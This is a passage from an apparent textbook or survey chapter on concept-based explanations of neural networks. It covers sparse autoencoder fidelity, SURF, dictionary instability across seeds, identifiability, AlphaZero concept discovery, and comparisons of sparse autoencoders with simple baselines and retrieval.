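The factorisation example has class weights (0.5, 1, 1) and two concepts, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0). For a weighted sum, the smallest possible L is the length of the weight vector, here √2.25 = 1.5. If two photographs have activations (3, 3, 0) and (2.4, 3, 1.2), the dictionary gives both the same concept amounts, 1.2 and 1, and rebuilds both as (2.4, 3, 1.2).

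| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between original and rebuilt activations | 1.34 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Original logit | 4.5 | 5.4 | |
| Logit from the rebuilt activations | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.64 |
| Best prediction from the amounts | 4.95 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

The chain of inequalities is 0.45 ≤ 0.64 ≤ 1.5 × 0.95 = 1.42. No function of the amounts can do better than 0.45, because the two photographs have the same amounts but different logits.

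On a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the fidelity error was about a quarter of its upper limit just before the final layer and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the output. So although a small reconstruction error guarantees similar outputs, the outputs can also be similar when the error is large.

According to the theory, if the decoder and the rest of the network compute only weighted sums plus a constant, the concept attributions and the constant add up exactly to the output from the rebuilt activations. For the first photograph, that output is 5.4 instead of the network's own 4.5, so the attribution error equals the fidelity error. Kůr and colleagues derived a limit for non-linear decoders, but in their experiments it was hundreds or thousands of times too large to be informative.

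A dictionary with one entry for each neuron would have no error on any of these measures, even if nobody could interpret any of the neurons. Low errors are therefore useful evidence only if people can interpret the dictionary's entries.

### Testing the explanation that people see

Users normally see a list of concepts, each with an amount and an importance, rather than the rebuilt activations, and try to understand the prediction from that list. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, test whether the list contains enough information. Their method, SURF, multiplies each concept's amount by its importance, adds the products to get a logit for every class, and compares these logits with the network's outputs. A formula that turns an explanation back into outputs in this way is called a surrogate.

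SURF measures the average error in the logits and the error in the probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the network's probabilities and the explanation's. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the explanation gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability error is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4. Both give the first class the highest probability, so comparing only the top class would show no error.

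Many earlier evaluations removed concepts in order of importance and measured how quickly the accuracy or the logit fell. Kumar and Ahuja reject these deletion tests for two reasons. First, nobody knows how to delete one concept completely without disturbing others, and existing methods do it in incompatible ways: ACE paints the pixels grey, MCD fills them in with plausible content, and CRAFT sets the concept's amount to zero. Second, the altered input or activations may be unlike anything the network normally handles, as can also happen when parts of a photograph are covered to check a saliency map. Someone could train a model to respond to such unnatural inputs in a way that hides a feature it uses on real ones.

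These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by deletion alone. Still, a deletion test shows what happens when something changes, which SURF doesn't. The objections are less serious when the change is realistic, as in photographs of the same apron on a man and a woman.

Complicated surrogates cause a different problem, because they can reproduce the network's outputs even when the explanation is poor. To demonstrate this, Kumar and Ahuja constructed three explanations with a known order of faithfulness. The first uses the network's own final weights as its concepts and importances, so it is perfectly faithful. The second keeps these concepts but makes the importances random, and the third makes both random. They used a ResNet-50 trained further on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, to compare SURF with the test that came with ICE and a version of Yeh and colleagues'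 test. The table gives the probability errors.

| Explanation | SURF | ICE's test | Yeh and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 0 | 0.865 |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

Random importance scores got a perfect result on ICE's test because the test never uses the scores. On Yeh and colleagues' test, the completely random explanation scored best. That test uses a small network with about a million adjustable parameters, enough to recover the right answers from meaningless directions.

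#### Results on Caltech-101

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Probability error | Average logit error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| Yeh and colleagues | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
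| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

CDISCO finds concepts with singular value decomposition, a method related to PCA. ICE almost always predicts the same top class as the network, but its probabilities are far off. An error of 0.628 would result if the network gave a class a probability of 1 and the explanation gave it only 0.37. The errors for CRAFT and for Yeh and colleagues' method are about the same as for random concepts.

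Sparse autoencoders did best here, but when the network predicted attributes of faces, MCD had a smaller logit error, 2.83 compared with 3.16 for sparse autoencoders. For a network that estimates people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average.

SURF can also help users choose the number of concepts. As Kumar and Ahuja added concepts, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and both eventually levelled off. Users can stop adding concepts at that point, since more would lengthen the explanation but hardly make it more faithful. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts, although it had done better in a deletion test in its original paper.

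SURF tests some methods on tasks they weren't designed for. ICE and CRAFT learn the concepts for zebras from zebra images, but SURF also uses these concepts to calculate the zebra logit for images of other classes, such as horses and lorries. Kumar and Ahuja name this as one reason for the large errors. Someone who wants to know only what raises the zebra logit in zebra photographs may not need accurate logits for other images. CRAFT's importances are also shares of variance and were not designed as weights. For the third crop in the factorisation example, multiplying the amounts by CRAFT's importances gives 0.31 + 0.69 = 1, although the logit is 5. A high SURF error for CRAFT shows that users can't calculate the output from its numbers, but its ranking of the concepts might still be right.

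SURF applies only to the network's final layer, because the output isn't a weighted sum of the activations in earlier layers. It also doesn't measure whether people can understand the concepts. The perfect explanation in the test consists of one direction for each class, but telling a user that a photograph scored high for "zebra" because it lies far along the zebra direction doesn't explain the score.

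### Dictionaries that depend on the starting point

Two dictionaries can rebuild the activations equally well and still contain different concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same language model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the entries of the two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

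For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries per dictionary, 30% of the entries were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 entries per dictionary, 42% were shared. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an average dictionary's entries had no match in any of the other eight.

One unmatched entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted well which texts would activate it, so the unmatched entries were not all noise. The closest entry in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to fragments inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss concepts that people would understand, and a concept's absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

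The shared fraction was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training. SAEs that penalise the total amount of all concepts were more stable than Top-k SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not count as a complete list of the features the model uses.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in image models. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity after the best pairing of concepts, and a Top-k SAE on the image model DINOv2 scored about 0.5. As a first approximation, they interpret this to mean that half the concepts survived and half were new, but the average would also be 0.5 if every concept had moved by 60 degrees.

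One remedy for unstable dictionaries is the archetypal sparse autoencoder (SAE), in which every dictionary entry must be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the activations were (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0), an entry could be (1, 1.5, 0.5) but not (5, 0, 0). This restricts the possible entries, and archetypal SAEs were about as stable as older dictionary learning methods. A relaxed version allows small departures from the averages and reconstructs the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE.

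A stable dictionary can still be wrong, because a procedure can return the same wrong concepts every time. If the only activations are (2, 3, 1) and (4, 3, 2), even repeated training could never lead the strict version to the concepts (2, 0, 1) or (0, 3, 0), because neither is a weighted average of those activations. For zebras that always stand on grass, it would keep returning mixtures of stripes and grass.

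### Readable concepts in random networks

How easily a dictionary's entries can be described is weak evidence about what a model has learned, although people often judge dictionaries this way. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to language models with random weights and found that automatic interpretability ratings of the entries did not distinguish these models from trained ones.

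Structure already present in the text can explain this result. Even a random network receives different inputs for a percentage sign and for the word "often", so its activations can distinguish them. An SAE can then learn an entry for percentage signs that is easy to interpret but reflects nothing the network learned. A saliency map is misleading in the same way when it outlines a bird for an untrained classifier.

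The finding is evidence against using readability to test whether concepts describe the model, but it doesn't settle whether SAEs find something more in trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the related question of whether SAEs beat random baselines. A study that claims readable concepts show what a model learned should also fit a dictionary to a randomised copy of the model and report which concepts appear only in the trained one. It should also test whether increasing or decreasing a concept changes the output as the concept's name suggests.

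### When data can settle which concepts are right

If several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, more data may or may not reveal the right one. Concepts are identifiable if perfect knowledge of the activations would determine them, apart from trivial differences such as their order.

Learning disentangled representations is a closely related problem. A disentangled representation has a separate number for each factor behind the data, such as an object's size and its colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning one without labels requires assumptions about both the model and the data.

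A simple case shows why. Let c₁ and c₂ be two independent factors that both follow the standard normal distribution. Now define

u = (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and v = (c₁ − c₂)/√2.

These mixtures are also independent and have the same distribution. If c₁ is size and c₂ is colour, each new factor mixes the two, but no amount of unlabelled data can show that size and colour are the original pair. Locatello and colleagues also found that, in practice, well-disentangled models seemed impossible to identify without labels. The longer *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

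*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, April 2026) gives a general way to work out which assumptions are enough to identify the true concepts. Some remixed sets of concepts produce the same activations as the true ones. Squires and Ravikumar prove, under some technical conditions, that the only sets that remain possible are those that satisfy the assumptions about the concepts themselves and about how they combine into activations. In the example, the mixtures u and v are still independent and still combine linearly, so they remain possible. If at most one of the factors is normally distributed, such mixtures are no longer independent, and essentially only the order of the concepts remains undetermined.

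For sparse dictionaries, the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale under these conditions:

- At most s concepts are active in any input, and every group of s concepts occurs together in freely varying amounts.
- The activations are exact weighted sums of the concept directions.
- Among any 2s directions, none is a combination of the others.

The number 2s comes from comparing two descriptions of the same activation vector. If each uses at most s concepts, subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2s directions that adds up to zero. The third condition allows this only if the two descriptions are identical. A further argument shows that the dictionary itself is unique.

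Ordinary SAEs don't enforce the third condition, so they lack this guarantee, although one can check whether a trained dictionary meets the condition. Even identifiable concepts may be hard to find. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the training objective's many local optima, where training can settle without reaching the best dictionary. Two runs can therefore produce different dictionaries even when the data are, in principle, enough to choose between them.

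### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg gave a more hopeful account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few features from a large fixed set, which they call atoms. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that describes all the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for one input. They also prove a theorem about dictionaries too small to hold all the atoms. With a suitable level of sparsity, these should recover the most common atoms first, and larger ones should add rarer atoms.

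They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in each of the five larger dictionaries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while the principal components of the same collections shared at most 15%.

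The theory can also explain why a broad concept sometimes disappears from a larger dictionary. A small dictionary might have one entry for pets. A medium one replaces it with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no entry is active for all pets. A large one has separate entries for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Peng and colleagues found this pattern in an entry for words beginning with "a", which weakened in medium dictionaries and returned in large ones. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more entries at once, so it may be mainly caused by too strict a limit on active concepts.

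These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose, who also found that the most frequently active entries tended to be shared across seeds. The number of shared entries can grow even as the percentage falls. The Llama dictionaries share 30% of their entries, or about 39,000, while the Pythia ones share 42%, or about 14,000, though the comparison is rough because the models differ. It seems reasonable to trust common concepts that recur across seeds and dictionary sizes more than rare ones found in a single run.

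The experiments don't prove that atoms exist. The theorem guarantees recovery of only a fraction of a dictionary, and that fraction shrinks as the dictionary grows, so the 70% is well above what it guarantees. Some of the agreement may come from the texts rather than the models, as the results for random networks suggest. Repeating the comparison on embedding models with random weights would show how much of it does.

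### Building the concepts into the network

A network can also be designed to use its concepts in its computation. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) places an SAE in the middle of an image classifier and passes only the SAE's reconstruction of the activations to the later layers. Because the classifier computes its logits from these concepts, the explanation no longer approximates a separate model.

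To trace the contributions, FaCT uses B-cos layers, which have no constant terms. For an input x and a weight vector w of length 1, a B-cos unit computes

(w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1),

where cos(w, x) measures how well the input lines up with the weights and B controls how much this alignment matters. For any given photograph, a stack of such layers amounts to a weighted sum, although the weights change from one photograph to the next. Each concept's amount times its weight is its contribution to the logit, and the contributions add up exactly, even for concepts in early layers. The same calculation divides a concept's amount among the pixels. In one photograph of a school bus, an early-layer concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit.

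Adding the SAE lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3% compared with the original B-cos networks. In a study, 38 volunteers rated FaCT's concepts as much easier to interpret than the network's own channels. The concepts are shared across classes, which helps explain errors. For example, when the network labelled a basketball picture "volleyball", the concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to the logits for both sports, and the user could see which other concepts supported only one.

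Exact contributions still don't predict what would happen if a concept were absent. For example, in a single B-cos unit with B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the cosine between w and x is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The second input contributes nothing because its weight is zero. But if it is removed, the cosine becomes 1 and the output rises to 3, so the second input was lowering the output by 1.2 despite its contribution of zero.

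Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also ran a deletion test. Removing concepts in order of their contributions lowered the logit faster than removing them in the order given by gradients or Sobol indices. Kumar and Ahuja's objections apply to this test too, though the exact sums don't depend on it. A different seed could still produce different concepts, but each dictionary would belong to a slightly different classifier and give exact contributions for it. FaCT is an option for someone who can choose which network to deploy, but it can't explain a conventional network already in use.

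## When to name concepts in advance and when to learn them

A learned dictionary takes more work to produce and check than a short concept list, so there should be a good reason to use one. The usual reasons are that labelled examples are expensive and subjective, that nobody can list a concept they haven't thought of, and that a network may use concepts people don't have.

### Labels and blind spots

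The need for labelled examples is a weak argument against naming concepts in advance. A CAV sometimes needs only 30 example pictures. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) reports that training a large sparse autoencoder takes about a billion activations, and someone then has to label the entries it learns. For text, a language model can now write the examples. In the same study, 25 such sentences, some with the concept and some without, were enough to build a detector for it.

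Labels are still expensive when only specialists can provide them, as with the clinical signs of melanoma. Even if the concepts are learned instead, a dermatologist has to decide afterwards what each one means. Subjectivity also moves to this later step, since different people may give the same learned concept different names.

The argument about blind spots is much better. Even someone who named a long list of concepts in advance would probably have left out the source tag on the horse photographs or ranked the ball above the jerseys for basketball.

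### Ideas that people lack

The best-known attempt to extract an unfamiliar concept from a network used AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without human games and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

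AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers recorded the activations z⁺ along the continuation it preferred and z⁻ along a worse one. They then looked for the vector v with the smallest total of absolute values that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step of the continuation.

The two sides must differ by some margin, because otherwise v = 0 would meet every condition. The resulting vector represents something that the preferred plan has more of, or something that it avoids if the inequality is reversed. The researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero with slightly different strengths preferred different moves. They searched two layers in which AlphaZero's own games produced more independent directions than grandmasters' games did (8,269 compared with 7,857 in one layer).

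Most of the vectors were useless, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For the concepts they kept, it improved more than it did after training on random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept a vector only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than directions from human games, and removed 27.1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both. Because the second filter considers only what grandmasters play, an idea that they understand but seldom risk could pass as new.

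The four grandmasters had all held a world championship title. Each first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
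| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply at least 0.3. Even so, the gain is more than two standard errors above zero.

The gain may not come from the concepts themselves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. They controlled for general improvement when teaching the program, by training it on random positions, but not when teaching the grandmasters. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have shown how much of the gain was specific to each concept.

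The concepts were also closer to familiar chess ideas than the phrase "superhuman knowledge" suggests. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen immediately. The pawn move creates a weakness that makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but the grandmaster missed this use of it. The study is stronger evidence that networks combine known ideas in unfamiliar ways than that they use concepts people can't grasp.

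Other work on chess gives some support both to naming concepts in advance and to learning them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human concepts could be predicted accurately from the program's activations, although it had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network and detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. A simpler possibility is that those layers discard information the network no longer needs to choose a move.

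#### Whether existing words are enough

Drawing on cases like AlphaZero, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even what a "sentiment" neuron tracks probably differs systematically from the human concept. Calling it "sentiment" encourages researchers to see what they expected. A new word would remind them that the meaning is still unknown, and people could combine it with ordinary language. Kim also led the work on TCAV, which relies on existing words.

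Researchers added a word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One new word stood for varied answers. Without this word in the prompt, the model nearly always said 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, and it had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number within 100 guesses. Uniform random guessing would have a 69% chance within ten guesses. With the new word in the prompt, the model's guesses became much more varied.

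This experiment teaches a human concept to a machine, so it can't show that human words fail to describe machine concepts. In another experiment, researchers went in the other direction. They trained a word on answers the model had rated highly, then asked for answers that were "extremely" or "extremely not" whatever the word meant. The model rated the first kind 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second kind 3.2. The researchers could describe the difference in plain English, because the sample answer of the first kind was effusive and the second was a refusal.

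Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept if the description is long enough, so the disagreement is mostly about convenience and bias. Their advice about bias is useful for any learned dictionary. A neutral name such as "entry 14" is safer than "stripes" until someone has tested the entry.

### What a fixed list does better

If the explanation is for people, someone has to say what a learned concept such as "entry 14" means. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, trained sparse autoencoders on an open-source relative of AlphaZero to find what distinguishes good continuations from bad ones. Poupart's examples have names such as "rook threat", which any club player would understand, and the paper accepts that automated methods can't fully replace human analysis. Even when the patterns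 are learned from the network, readers see them described in the vocabulary of the person who names them.

A dictionary may also lack a single entry for the concept the user cares about, which precision and recall can help to show. An entry's precision is the share of its activating inputs that contain the concept, and its recall is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate it. Suppose 100 posts on a forum are about baseball. An entry that activates on 50 of them and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it may stand for something narrower, such as pitching. An entry that activates on all 100 and on 300 posts about other sports has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so it probably stands for sport in general. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matches entries to labels with a score that is high only if both numbers are high.

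There may be no single entry that does well on both. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to detect whether a historical figure was a politician and concluded that the task needed all eight entries they had selected.

The question "Does the apron classifier use gender?" already names the concept, so a user can test it directly by comparing the classifier's outputs on matched photographs of men and women in the same apron. A learned dictionary might have separate entries for long hair, dresses and women in kitchens, which the user would have to combine to represent gender. If no entry seemed related to gender, that would be only weak evidence that the classifier ignores it, since another training run can produce different entries.

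### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

In early 2025, two large studies tested whether sparse autoencoders help with concepts that the user specifies. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks on text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet expresses happiness. For each task, they picked the dictionary entries whose average activation differed most between the two answers and trained a linear classifier on up to 128 of them. They compared this approach with five standard methods that used the language model's activations directly, including an ordinary linear classifier.

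They then imagined a practitioner who tries every method and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding sparse autoencoders to the options changed the choice in 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on new test data fell slightly. A method can score best on validation data by luck, so an extra option is only worth having if it is often truly better.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected the dictionary to help most under difficult conditions, because a few meaningful entries should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw activations. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half the labels. They also changed the test texts, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Sparse autoencoders did not improve average performance in any of these conditions.

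The other study, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), used 500 concepts and tested steering as well as detection. Steering means changing a model's activations so that its output contains a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model scores each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than steering with a sparse autoencoder, and so did further training on suitable responses. Four simple methods also beat the sparse autoencoder at detection.

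A dictionary rebuilds activations imperfectly, so a classifier that uses its entries has less information than one that uses the activations. Prompting does well because developers train language models to follow instructions. After the two studies, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

### Known and unknown concepts

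Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, reply that both studies tested the wrong use. Users supply the concept in detection and steering, but in discovery they start with a question, such as "What makes people click on a headline?", and want concepts as the answer. A linear classifier trained to detect surprise can't be used to discover that surprise is worth detecting, because the user has to choose that concept before training.

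Their main example comes from an earlier study by the same five researchers. They trained a sparse autoencoder on vectors representing news headlines, selected the entries that predicted how many people engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe each one. Compared with alternatives such as asking a language model directly, more of the resulting hypotheses were statistically significant, and raters found them more helpful.

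Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs provide another case. A language model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it" and completed the couplet with "rabbit". An entry for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and changing the activations confirmed this. Other researchers used the same approach to study human ratings of chatbot answers, and found that raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability.

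The distinction explains why the same tool can fail at one task and help with another, but it doesn't fit all the evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues also used dictionary entries for discovery, looking for misleading patterns and labelling errors in their datasets. They found some, but simpler methods achieved similar results. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe that study only as a test of known concepts.

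The headline study also explains how readers engage with headlines, not how a network reasons. A researcher can apply the same procedure to a classifier by replacing "engagement" with the classifier's output. The procedure then finds concepts that correlate with the output, but the classifier may use only some of them. If every zebra in the data stands on grass, a "grass" entry will predict the zebra logit whether or not the network relies on grass.

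Peng, Movva and colleagues also argue that, whatever the method of discovery, people no longer need an entry once it has a name, because they can label new data for the named concept directly. If people label which headlines are about protest and those labels fail to predict engagement, the hypothesis is wrong, however well the entry predicted engagement. An unreliable entry therefore does less harm in discovery than in detection, where its mistakes directly affect the result.

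### Later results

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen improved steering with sparse autoencoders. They named entries by matching them to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of asking a language model for descriptions. They also chose a separate steering strength for each entry, whereas *AxBench* had used the same strength for all. With these changes, sparse autoencoders worked almost as well as a light form of retraining, but still not as well as prompting.

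The procedure discards entries that seem to have little effect on the output, then keeps only the 50 best matches between the remaining entries and tags. This shows that some entries steer well, but a user who needs a particular concept may not find it among the 50. The procedure also requires labelled data, which learned concepts were supposed to make unnecessary.

Balasubramanian and Feizi challenged the use of sparse autoencoders even for discovering concepts. Their method, HARP (July 2026), involves no training. It stores 26 million activation vectors from a language model, each with the text around the word that produced it. To explain a new vector, an AI agent looks up the most similar stored vectors, reads their texts and guesses a common theme. It averages some of the matching vectors to get a direction for the theme, removes that direction from the new vector and searches again with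 what is left.

In the factorisation example, the activations are (2, 3, 1). If the first search returns the direction (0, 1, 0), removing that direction leaves (2, 0, 1), and the next search can find the other concept.

The researchers compared HARP with a large sparse autoencoder on 200 summaries of congressional bills and 200 Wikipedia passages. They averaged the activations over each passage and took each method's five main concepts. A language model then judged these against the passages and against concepts that people had written down. HARP covered more of the passages' main concepts, and its descriptions were more specific. It was also better at detecting ten specified concepts, with an average AUC of 0.89 compared with 0.70, although those concepts came from the labels of the autoencoder's own entries.

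HARP's stored texts contained little legal writing, so for the bills the researchers added some legal documents, but they did not give the autoencoder corresponding training. Being able to add texts is an advantage of the method, as they say, but it makes the comparison less equal. The task also differs from the one Peng, Movva and colleagues have in mind. Finding the themes of one passage is a single-prediction problem, whereas finding what predicts engagement means comparing thousands of headlines. HARP also used an existing autoencoder, while the headline study trained one on its own data.

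HARP is still a serious challenge to the case for training dictionaries, but not to the case for discovering concepts, because its user doesn't supply a concept list either. Anyone planning to train a sparse autoencoder should first check whether retrieving similar examples and reading them gives the same answer. For an image classifier, that would mean looking up the crops with the most similar activations.

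### If single neurons are readable

Peng, Movva and colleagues explain that researchers turned to learned dictionaries largely because single neurons in language models tend to encode many concepts at once. If a particular network's neurons were readable, they could serve as the dictionary. Researchers would then have no dictionary training to repeat with another seed and no reconstruction error, and the explanation would refer to parts that the network computes with. Achtibat and colleagues already use the channels of image classifiers this way.

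People would still have to name the neurons, and even if each neuron responds to only one thing, several neurons may respond to the same concept. If 40 neurons each respond to a different kind of stripe, every neuron is readable but none represents "striped". Neurons may also be harder to read than learned concepts, as the volunteers who rated FaCT found for the channels of an image classifier. For a new network, it would be sensible to try naming a random sample of neurons first, and to train a dictionary only if many of them make no sense.

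### Learning a concept and then testing it

Most investigations can use both approaches, first learning concepts to form a hypothesis and then naming concepts to test it. Suppose a classifier labels some horses as zebras and nobody knows why. The numbers in this example are invented.

The investigator takes the horse photographs that the network gets wrong, sets half aside and fits a dictionary of 25 concepts to the rest. Entry 14 adds the most to the gap between the zebra and horse logits. The crops where it is strongest all show horses behind white railings, which suggests the name "fence", but some crops where it is moderately strong show the shadow of a slatted roof on a horse's back. The investigator therefore writes down "fence" and "bars across the body" as candidate names and checks that the half set aside contains examples of both.

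The next step is to collect new photographs from another source. With 25 entries, one may look important by chance in the original pictures, and a test on the same pictures would repeat the mistake. People who can't see the entry's values label the new photographs for fences and for bars. Comparing these labels with the entry's values shows whether it tracks either concept, and the labeled photographs can also serve as examples for two CAVs.

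For the decisive test, the investigator takes 100 new pictures of horses in open fields and edits each one in four ways. A solid board in front of the horse serves as a control, because it hides part of the body without creating bars.

| Version of the photograph | Labelled "zebra" |
|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 100 |
| Solid board in front of the horse | 3 of 100 |
| Fence behind the horse | 4 of 100 |
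| Fence in front of the horse | 30 of 100 |
| Barred shadow on the horse | 27 of 100 |

Suppose the model classifies 28 of the horses as zebras only with the fence in front, and one only with the board. If the two edits had the same effect, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in nine million repeats of the experiment. Suppose also that the barred shadow alone has nearly the same effect as the fence in front, and that a fence behind the horse has almost none. "Bars across the body" is then a better name for the concept than "fence".

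An engineer who had trusted the original name might have added training pictures of horses standing near fences, which would probably not have fixed the problem. Pictures of horses with bars of light and shade across them are more likely to help. The investigator can then add "bars across the body" to a fixed concept list and repeat the edits on the retrained network. If none of the edits had changed the predictions, the investigator would have tried another dictionary entry.

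## Which kind of explanation helps on tasks with a known answer

The investigator with the misclassified horses had to work out what entry 14 stood for before editing any pictures. Researchers can measure how well people do this by giving them tasks with known answers. These tasks require people to say something about the model, which makes them harder than matching a highlighted concept to similar pictures, as participants did in Elisha and colleagues' study.

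### Predicting the model's output

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output on new inputs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, turned this idea into a test. Participants study photographs together with the model's predictions, and some of them also see explanations. Everyone then predicts the model's output for new photographs without any explanations. The utility score after K training photographs is

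Utility-K = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them.

Accuracy here means agreement with the model, even where the model is wrong. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference, and a lower score means they did harm.

The study recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned about 30 to each combination of task and explanation. Each person completed three rounds of five training photographs and seven test photographs, and the overall score combines the rounds. A control group saw heatmaps computed from the photograph alone, because any heatmap might make people pay more attention.

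All three tasks had two classes. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Half of the predictions shown were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help. The second task used leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart by shape. The third used a standard ImageNet network that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes, and again half of the predictions shown were wrong.

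Grad-CAM did best on the husky task. People who had trained with it were right 82% of the time on average, compared with 62% for those without explanations, which gives a score of 1.34. On the leaf task, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best, with a score of 1.13. On the fox task, none of the six saliency methods scored above 1.00.

Scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable, because the maximum depends on how well people do without explanations. Without them, people were right 62% of the time on the husky task and 75% on the leaves task, so perfect predictions would score about 1.62 and 1.33. Grad-CAM achieved 54% of the possible improvement on the husky task, and SmoothGrad achieved 40% on the leaves task.

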